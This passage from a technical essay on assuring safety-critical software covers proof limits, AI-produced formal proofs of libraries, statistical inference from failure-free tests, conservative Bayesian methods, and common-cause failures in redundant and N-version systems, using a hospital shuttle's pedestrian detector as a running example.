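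A valid proof may not describe the real machine, and checking whether it does requires observation. The specification may be wrong, or it may rest on an assumption about the environment that no longer holds. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused the inertial reference system of Ariane 4. The new rocket's greater horizontal velocity caused an arithmetic overflow, and the rocket was lost. Rushby attributes the loss to a failure to record assumptions, including one about the maximum velocity. A proof that the software could not overflow at Ariane 4's velocities would have been correct but would not have prevented the loss.

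The hardware may also differ from its model, for instance if a memory chip is faulty. The proof checker may have a bug, although this is a smaller worry because the critical part of a checker is short and many people use it. Finally, a proof about source code does not rule out faults introduced by the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions. One answer is to verify the compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler that researchers verified in 2005, among the landmarks of the field. The alternative is to prove properties of the machine code directly, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports doing this for a complete program on Linux and the x86 processors common in PCs.

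### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The standard example of how much work proof can take is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

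The researchers began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property, which is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 test programs, and a checker called Rocq verified the proofs. The work took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines.

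The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the new project's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. A library that decodes images could satisfy the new specification and still return the wrong picture every time. Even so, the cost has fallen far enough to make proof a realistic option for ordinary components that no standard would have required anyone to verify. A firm could plausibly repeat the proof whenever it updates its software, so that the evidence always applies to the current version.

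The project also shows how much testing can miss. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs in these libraries that Google's fuzzing service had missed. When the researchers had to patch a library first, the proof covers only the patched version.

The guarantee applies only to the 239 test programs and to a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. It covers only single-threaded programs and excludes hardware faults and dynamic linking, in which a program loads some of its code only when it runs. To cite one of these proofs in a safety case, an engineer would have to show, with tests and other usual kinds of evidence, that the product uses the library in the same way on a processor that matches the model.

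As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is checking their assumptions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that the reader has to trust. This leaves people far less to check, but 26,000 lines could still easily contain a mistake. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the Signal figures support it.

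In another part of the October project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. The proof relied on a formal description of how CPython behaves. That description could have been wrong, so comparing the two interpreters directly was still a useful check. OpenNET reports that they agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and that the differences were known edge cases.

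In aviation, cheaper proofs of code would strengthen the part of the argument that already has the best record. If half of an assessor's 1% doubt about a flight-control program concerns the code and half the requirements, a perfect proof of the code would reduce the doubt only to 0.5%. The benefit could be greater for the shuttle, whose developers have no such record. They could prove that the brake controller always issues a braking command within a tenth of a second of receiving a signal that someone is in the way. They would still have to rely on the 400 test runs for evidence that the detector sends that signal in low sun.

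## Inferring a failure rate from tests and failure-free operation

The shuttle firm has to infer from its 400 failure-free test runs how often the detector misses a person in low sun. The inference requires a little statistics and several assumptions about how the runs came about.

### The failure-free rule

Let p be the probability that a system fails on one demand. If demands are independent, the system completes n of them without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The standard calculation finds the n at which this probability falls to 5%:

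(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so about 3/p failure-free demands give "95% confidence" that the failure probability is no higher than p. For 99% confidence the number is about 4.6/p, since ln 0.01 is about −4.6. The same rule applies to hours of continuous operation, with p as the failure rate per hour.

By this rule, the 400 runs support a bound of 3/400, or one miss in about 133 encounters. A bound of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure. A rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, would take 300 million failure-free hours.

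"95% confidence" in a bound on the failure probability means that if the true probability were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. This limits P(e|not h), the probability that an unsafe system would pass, but doesn't establish how likely the system was to be safe in the first place. The phrase is easily misread as a 95% probability that the claim is true. Even *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the condition.

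The difference can be large. If one program in ten never fails and the other nine have failure rates just above a bound of one in 10,000 demands, almost a third of the programs that complete 30,000 demands without failure exceed the bound.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, needs almost exactly the same number of demands as the classical rule. With that prior, the confidence level can be read as a probability. But a uniform prior gives software only one chance in 10,000 of having a failure probability below one in 10,000, which is a strange belief about a carefully built program.

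### Rates too low to test

The rule becomes a serious obstacle at the failure rates aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission should be 10⁻⁹. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and testing more than ten is rarely affordable. These figures understate the time needed, because one observed failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. By the failure-free rule, 95% confidence would take three times as long.

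Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can hardly run faster than real time.

Software usually becomes more reliable as engineers find and fix its faults. A reliability growth model is fitted to that improvement and predicts how reliable the program will be after further fixes, which might save testing time. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level,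 about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By this extrapolation, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues perfectly over many orders of magnitude beyond the data.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to failure rose only 3.7-fold. In some large systems, about a third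 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

A worse problem with using a trend in a safety argument is that the certifier needs to know about the latest version, and the last fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. A growth model treats the latest change as a continuation of the earlier ones, so it will not reveal a new fault until the program fails again. Zhao and colleagues raise the same objection to fitting trends to records of safety drivers taking over from self-driving cars. They consider such trends useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

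Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a failure-free period shows about the future if the observer starts with no useful prior knowledge. With a prior chosen to represent such ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To have an even chance of surviving the next 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failure. Prior knowledge can make up for missing hours of observation, but nearly all the confidence must then come from that knowledge. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in that chance before testing begins.

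Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought that their message still held, while the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in 10⁷, but a proposed newer design required one in 10⁹. Under the failure-free rule, showing this would take three billion demands without a failure. If a simulator took one second for each, a thousand computers could finish in about five weeks, so computing time may no longer be the obstacle. The doubt then moves, as Littlewood and Strigini say, to the test harness, which supplies the inputs, and to the oracle, which decides whether the outputs are correct, and the simulated demands cannot show that the simulator behaves like the reactor.

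They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit depends on the system, the confidence required and the money available for tests. This seems right, and it means that Rushby's estimate of about 10⁻⁴ as the lowest failure probability testing can support is a rule of thumb for complex systems. Testing might support a considerably lower probability for a shutdown program of a few lines.

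### Software that is "proven in use"

A long service record can seem like a way to avoid the cost of testing. An annex to IEC 61508 gives initial guidance on inferring the reliability of existing software from its operating history. Suppliers who argue this way call their software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers would like to just "put in the numbers" and conclude that their product is good enough for some SIL.

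They describe a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a relevant failure. The failure-free rule requires only 3 × 10⁷ hours for the upper limit of SIL 3, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. (The annex's own table requires ten times as many, because it uses the lower limit of the band.) However, the rule applies only if three conditions hold.

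The runs have to be independent, with the same probability of failure each time. A nuclear protection system that resets itself after every demand may satisfy this. An operating system retains information as it runs, so the natural choice for a single run is a whole session from start-up to shut-down, and 10⁸ hours may contain far fewer sessions than the client supposes. Even then, one session can affect the next, because the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared when it boots and uses the leftover contents to generate random numbers.

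The rule also holds only if someone notices every failure. If users notice only half of the failures, at random, a clean record supports a bound twice as high as the one the rule gives. If they never notice a particular type of failure, the record supports no bound on how often that type occurs.

Finally, the inputs in the new use must have the same distribution as the inputs in the record. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not merely similar, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs triggers this mode, which lets a technician look at internal data but stops the software from performing its critical function. The supplier reasonably leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history. The client's application matches that history except that it occasionally produces the same combination of inputs,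 so the software fails repeatedly in its new role even though its record was accurate.

The distributions do not strictly have to be identical. If each run starts afresh and the two distributions differ by at most δ in the probability they give to any set of inputs, the failure probability can rise by at most δ. But this is little help to a client who wants to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, because δ would have to be smaller than that. Showing this by observation alone could take about as much data as testing the software from scratch.

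Ladkin and Littlewood's other example concerns a cause of failure that nobody knew about. The developers of a moderately critical application assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. It did not need location data, and the developers had explicitly tried to avoid such a dependency. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

More hours of ordinary operation would not have revealed this, because the signal was presumably available almost all the time. An operating record cannot show whether software depends on a condition that never changed. The assessors found out by changing the condition themselves. Similarly, in the maintenance mode case, the software had been reliable partly because a particular input never arrived. Past reliability carries over to a new use only if its causes do too, and counting hours of operation does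 not identify those causes.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, go further and argue that most software does not satisfy the assumptions. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and produces a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 correct runs, the failure-free rule gives 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than one run in 20,000, but the program is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failure before it fails on the next leap day.

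These examples violate the conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood set, so they do not refute the rule. In the example with the counter, the bound even holds as a long-run average, since the program fails once in 65,536 runs, but the failures do not occur at random. If a thousand vehicles started their counters together, they could all fail together, and a safety case that relied on the average rate would not account for this main danger. Daniels and Tudor make the related point that running a fleet of a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence about what happens in the second hour.

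The dispute is partly about which practice to encourage. DO-178C warns against assigning software a failure rate based on its level, and states that existing methods of predicting reliability from development data do not give trustworthy results. IEC 61508 allows statistical evidence. Both positions are compatible with using the failure-free rule where engineers can show that its conditions hold. But engineers generally need to know how the software works inside to show this, and buyers often turn to an operating record because they lack that knowledge.

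### Conservative Bayesian inference

Knowledge of how engineers built and checked the software should also reduce the amount of testing needed. The failure-free rule cannot take this knowledge into account. Bayesian inference can, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which specifies how probable the assessor considers every possible value of p before the test. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so statisticians often choose a convenient formula instead, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this introduces unjustified assumptions. Those assumptions can determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures.

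Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the assessor can defend and takes the worst prior consistent with them. Suppose the assessor can defend only the belief that, with probability θ, p is no higher than some target ε, and wants to establish the weaker claim that p is no higher than b, where b is larger than ε. Zhao and colleagues prove which prior gives this claim the least support. The reasoning for a failure-free record of n demands is as follows.

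1. A system with failure probability x produces the record with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. The probability θ at or below ε therefore supports the claim least if all of it lies exactly at ε.
2. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above b.
3. Above b, the systems most likely to have produced a clean record are those that only just miss the bound. The worst prior therefore puts all of 1 − θ immediately above b.

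Only two values of p remain, and Bayes' theorem gives the lowest possible probability that the claim is true after the test:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

An assessor might be 90% confident that p is below 10⁻⁵ and want to be 95% confident that it is below 10⁻⁴. The odds on the claim start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each failure-free demand multiplies them by (1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻⁴), or about 1.00009. The assessor therefore needs ln(19/9)/0.00009, or about 8,300, failure-free demands, compared with 30,000 under the classical rule.

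In this example, conservative inference needs fewer tests than the classical rule only if the prior confidence exceeds roughly 56%. The number of tests required rises to about 32,700 if the prior confidence is 50% instead of 90%, and to about 57,000 if it is 10%. Testing can never establish a claim stricter than ε on this basis, because the assessor has expressed no belief about how far below ε the failure probability might be, so the worst-case prior assumes that it is never below ε.

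### When the prior is wrong

The method's guarantee holds whatever the unspecified details of the prior, but it depends on the 90% being right. If the evidence justified only 50%, the guaranteed probability that the claim is true after 8,300 clean demands is 68%, not 95%. If the evidence justified 10%, the guaranteed probability is 19%.

This happens because 8,300 demands are a weak test of a bound of 10⁻⁴. A program that just misses the bound has a 44% chance of completing them without failure, and a 5% chance of completing the 30,000 that the classical rule requires. A program exactly at the target of 10⁻⁵ has a 92% chance of completing the 8,300, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.1 and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is 0.36. The assessor had most of the final confidence before the test, and one who began at 95% would not have needed to test.

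So the argument depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues also suggest counting how many similar systems turned out to be as good as intended, then reducing the figure somewhat to be cautious. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how much history this takes. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded all n times, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. But a success means a program that fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and confirming that for one program at 95% confidence takes 300,000 demands without a failure. The eight programs would also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no accepted measure of similarity between programs.

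The inference can also go wrong if the assessor reuses a worst-case prior for a different claim. The prior above is the worst case for the claim that p is below a bound, but not for claims about the average failure rate or the probability that the system survives its next thousand demands. Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong prior always gives results that are too optimistic. An assessor who wants a conservative answer for a new claim therefore has to redo the optimisation.

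Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved this problem for the probability of future failure-free operation. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands. With a complete uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p needs about 46,900, roughly ten times as many, because the assessment no longer relies on the details of a prior chosen for convenience.

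One observed failure raises the total number of demands required to 9,229 with the uniform prior and to about 52,300 with the conservative one. If the assessor has stated only a single belief of the form used above, one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many successes are also observed. Under the worst prior, the good systems are perfect, so the failure rules them out, and the rest fail almost every time. This looks absurd for a program that has just handled a million demands. Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee can only be as strong as the stated beliefs allow, and that the remedy is to justify more beliefs.

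Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to begin a new count.

### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations treat each demand as a separate trial, but real demands often come in clusters. A self-driving car that enters fog may make several mistakes in a row, and a corrupted memory can affect every run until somebody restarts the machine. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds one parameter to the model, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this probability is higher than p, results tend to repeat. In the extreme case, every run repeats the result of the first, so 100,000 clean runs provide no more evidence than one.

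Correlation between tests matters even if the assessor thinks it is unlikely. In one calculation, 100,000 clean tests give a 99% confidence bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

A longer clean record can eventually reduce confidence. If the example with 90% prior confidence also allows a 1% probability that the runs are positively correlated, the guaranteed confidence in the bound of 10⁻⁴ peaks at about 98% after some 45,000 clean demands and falls to 38% by 500,000. It falls because the worst prior puts the good systems at exactly 10⁻⁵, where they would be expected to fail about five times in 500,000 demands, while a system just above the bound whose runs all have the same outcome as the first has almost a 100% chance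 of a clean record of any length.

The calculation is better understood as a warning that the assessor's stated beliefs do not account for half a million successes than as a reason to think the software is probably bad. Either the software has a failure rate far below 10⁻⁵ or something is wrong with the tests, and the assessor has given no reason to prefer either explanation. Salako and Zhao mention two possible problems with the tests, which are that the test cases are all easy and that the oracles miss failures. A few failures can help, because they show that the tests can reveal failures. If the assessor has some confidence that the software is fault-free, further clean runs no longer reduce confidence in the software, though that confidence levels off below certainty.

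This doubt applies to the shuttle's 400 runs, which all used the same dummy on the same track. The firm could cover part of the camera to check that the logging program records misses.

### Reusing a record after a change

Firms rarely keep the software and its surroundings fixed long enough to collect 30,000 demands. An assessor who starts again after every update discards a lot of evidence, but one who simply adds the old record to the new assumes that the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old. In their example, version A has completed just enough failure-free operation to meet a bound with 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no tests of its own. If the assessor is 99% certain, B needs a little over a quarter as much failure-free operation as A did, and at 80%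 it needs about two and a half times as much as A.

The last result seems perverse, since an assessor who ignored version A might need less. It arises because A's assessment began with a strong belief about A's quality, while the assessment of B starts only from the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. If the assessor has independent grounds for believing in B, the calculation should include them too.

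*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an automated vehicle that moves to a new operating area. The assessor is 90% confident that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving there, compared with 14% in the old area. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, the guaranteed confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 90%. Further evidence from the old area adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about how the two areas compare, and driving in the old one cannot resolve that.

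Operators can also collect the evidence in stages, as in the bootstrapping that Rushby and colleagues proposed for airliners. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that turns this into a policy for automated vehicles. Under that policy, each stage of deployment depends on a conservative bound on the probability of no failure in the next period.

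How far each stage can go depends heavily on the prior. An observer who starts from ignorance can give the system only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, which would be a reckless basis for expanding a fleet. If the assessor can defend 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, Salako and Muhammad's formula guarantees at least a 97% chance of surviving as many demands again, and about 93% for ten times as many. The record in service becomes much more useful once there is good reason to believe that the software might be free of dangerous faults, and that reason has to come from the design and its verification. There is no such reason for the shuttle's detector, which will certainly miss somebody under some conditions.

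## Redundant components and failures with a common cause

The shuttle firm could add a second detector, so that the shuttle brakes if either one detects a person. If each detector fails on one demand in 10,000, multiplying the two figures gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ that both fail. Testing could support the figure for each detector, but it could hardly support the figure for the pair. Very low failure rates in safety cases usually come from this kind of calculation.

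The multiplication is valid only if the detectors fail independently, so that one failing does not make the other more likely to fail. In practice this is a causal claim that nothing the detectors share, such as a power supply, a design fault or the weather, tends to make both fail. If everything that defeats the first detector also defeats the second, the pair still fails on one demand in 10,000.

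Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate how much a system's estimated failure probability depends on the assumption that redundant versions fail independently. In their example, three versions of a control program run once a second and vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If nothing is known about how their failures coincide, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

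Testing can refute independence but can't establish it at these rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An assessor who concluded that the versions were independent would claim a joint failure rate over 300 times too low.

### Copies and the beta-factor

Independence is a reasonable starting point for hardware that wears out, provided that the components have separate housings and power supplies. Even so, the same heat, vibration or maintenance mistake can affect all of them. Hardware analysts commonly allow for this with a beta-factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its twin. If each component fails with probability p, then:

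P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 10⁻⁸, so nearly all the risk comes from shared causes. The second component makes the system at most 20 times more reliable, however good each component is. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating β by scoring factors such as how well the components are separated and how much they differ, so the estimate is a numerical judgement about causes.

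Identical copies of a program offer no protection against a design fault if they receive the same inputs. Ariane 5 had a backup inertial reference system, but it ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason as the active one. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a more recent case. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed at Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and used manual braking to stop the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known failure of this kind.

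### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The natural response is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the program from the same specification and a voter selects the majority output. Supporters hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by having students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever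 any of a version's 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 such inputs would be expected from the individual failure rates if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

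The common faults appeared in versions from both universities, so attending the same class does not explain them. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, others overlooked one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

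Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 tests were far too few and that the program was small. They also said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults and that their own experiments had given different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the 200 tests were used only to decide which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. In one of the UCLA experiments, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, although they concede that those inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The UCLA study that the critics relied on most counted identical faults and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, never tested for independence. Programs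 can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults does not show whether the programs fail independently.

A later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, answers the critics better. It used 20 versions written at four universities by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, these versions did not fail independently either. The objection about scale is still partly valid, because none of these experiments used large programs written by professionals.

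Voting still reduced failures, with three-version systems failing on average on 0.004% of inputs, about one-seventeenth of the single-version rate. If the versions had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about one input in a million, less than one-thirtieth of the observed rate. A certifier who accepted the multiplication of failure probabilities would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of using three versions.

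### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown why this should be expected. Let θ(x), the difficulty of a demand x, be the probability of failure on x for a version picked at random from all those that such teams might write.

1. Two separately written versions both fail on a given demand x with probability θ(x)², because nothing else links them once the demand is fixed.
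2. In service the demands vary, so the probability that both fail on a random demand is the average of θ(x)² over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs.
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally difficult, which seems implausible for any real task.

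Suppose each version fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of demands and never fails on the rest. The mean difficulty is 0.001, so assuming independence gives a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶. But both versions fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 on the hard 1% of demands, so the actual joint failure probability is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. If one version fails, the demand must be a hard one, so the other fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

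This happens even though the teams never communicate and need not make the same mistake, because the demand itself is the common cause. Keeping the teams apart removes other links between them, but both programs must still handle the same demands.

Adding versions improves reliability less than it would if versions failed independently. In one example with an assumed spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee find that it takes 17 versions to reach a failure probability below 10⁻⁹, compared with five under independence. If more than half of all possible versions fail on certain demands, adding versions makes a wrong majority on those demands more likely.

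The result is an average over all the programs that teams might have written, but a certifier has to judge one particular set. In Knight and Leveson's data, when one version failed, any other given version failed with it about 2% of the time on average, which would look respectable as a beta-factor. For individual pairs, however, the overlap ranged from none of a version's failures to all of them. Nobody can measure θ(x) for every demand either, so the theory is much more useful for showing that a claim of independence is unjustified than for calculating how often versions will fail together.

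### Making the versions different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that have to use different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. Each method then has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the same demands are hard for both methods, and unlike a variance it can be negative. If method A has trouble with 1% of demands and method B with a different 1%, the two versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If the same 1% is hard for both, the joint failure probability is again 10⁻⁴. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think the covariance is probably not negative in practice.

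Some evidence supports forcing differences between programs. Ashmore and colleagues cite a study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, which found more diversity between programs in different languages. For example, programmers were more likely to get a certain kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal. But the benefit shrank as the programs became more reliable, and using different languages does not correct a mistake in the requirements that every team receives.

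Aircraft makers have been cautious about relying on diversity. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, with different processors and four different programs between them. Airbus treated these differences as an extra precaution and did not use them to justify less work on each program. The differences proved useful when an air-conditioning failure and a batch of components with too narrow a temperature range disabled both computers of one type, and the other type took over.

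Boeing found on an earlier project that its separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent, so for the 777 it relied mainly on different processors and compilers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Boeing also wanted to avoid restricting the teams' communication with the system engineers. That communication helps to catch mistakes in requirements, which have caused incidents with airliners, so Boeing's choice seems sensible.

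### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid assuming independent failures by multiplying two different quantities. Their example is the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and may have no design faults.

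Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning not fault-free. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because the demand cannot affect whether B is imperfect. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but any fault in B was there before the demand arrived. The result is an upper bound because it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.

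The regulator accepted a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the primary system. If an assessor is 99% confident that the secondary system has no design faults, the probability that both systems fail is at most 10⁻⁵. Reaching the 10⁻⁷ required of the whole protection system this way would take 99.99% confidence, which is a very strong claim even for a simple circuit.

The assessor's uncertainty about p_A and p_B can also reintroduce dependence. Suppose both channels rely on one hazard analysis, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is sound. If it is sound, p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³. If not, they are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Multiplying the two averages gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the average of the products is 10⁻⁴, about eight times higher. The assessor has to account for the possible flaw in the shared analysis before multiplying.

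Letting either channel act alone also increases false alarms. An unnecessary reactor shutdown can be safe, though it costs money, but an unnecessary stop may leave the hospital shuttle blocking the ambulance entrance.

### Two detectors on the shuttle

If the shuttle's two detectors are neural networks trained on similar data, they resemble two versions written by the same method. A person in a wheelchair at dusk may be rare in both training sets, and so hard for both networks to detect. Training the second network from a different random starting point changes some of its mistakes but does not add the missing examples. The same concern applies to programs written by AI. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun generating many versions of a specification with language models because each version is now so cheap. Versions from a single model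 may well have trouble with the same demands.

The firm can look for this by running both networks on the same 10,000 recorded encounters. If each network misses ten people and their misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is 0.01, so one joint miss would be strong evidence against independence. But if there were no joint misses, the failure-free rule would only support an upper bound of three in 10,000 on the joint miss rate, not the one in a million given by multiplying the two networks' miss rates.

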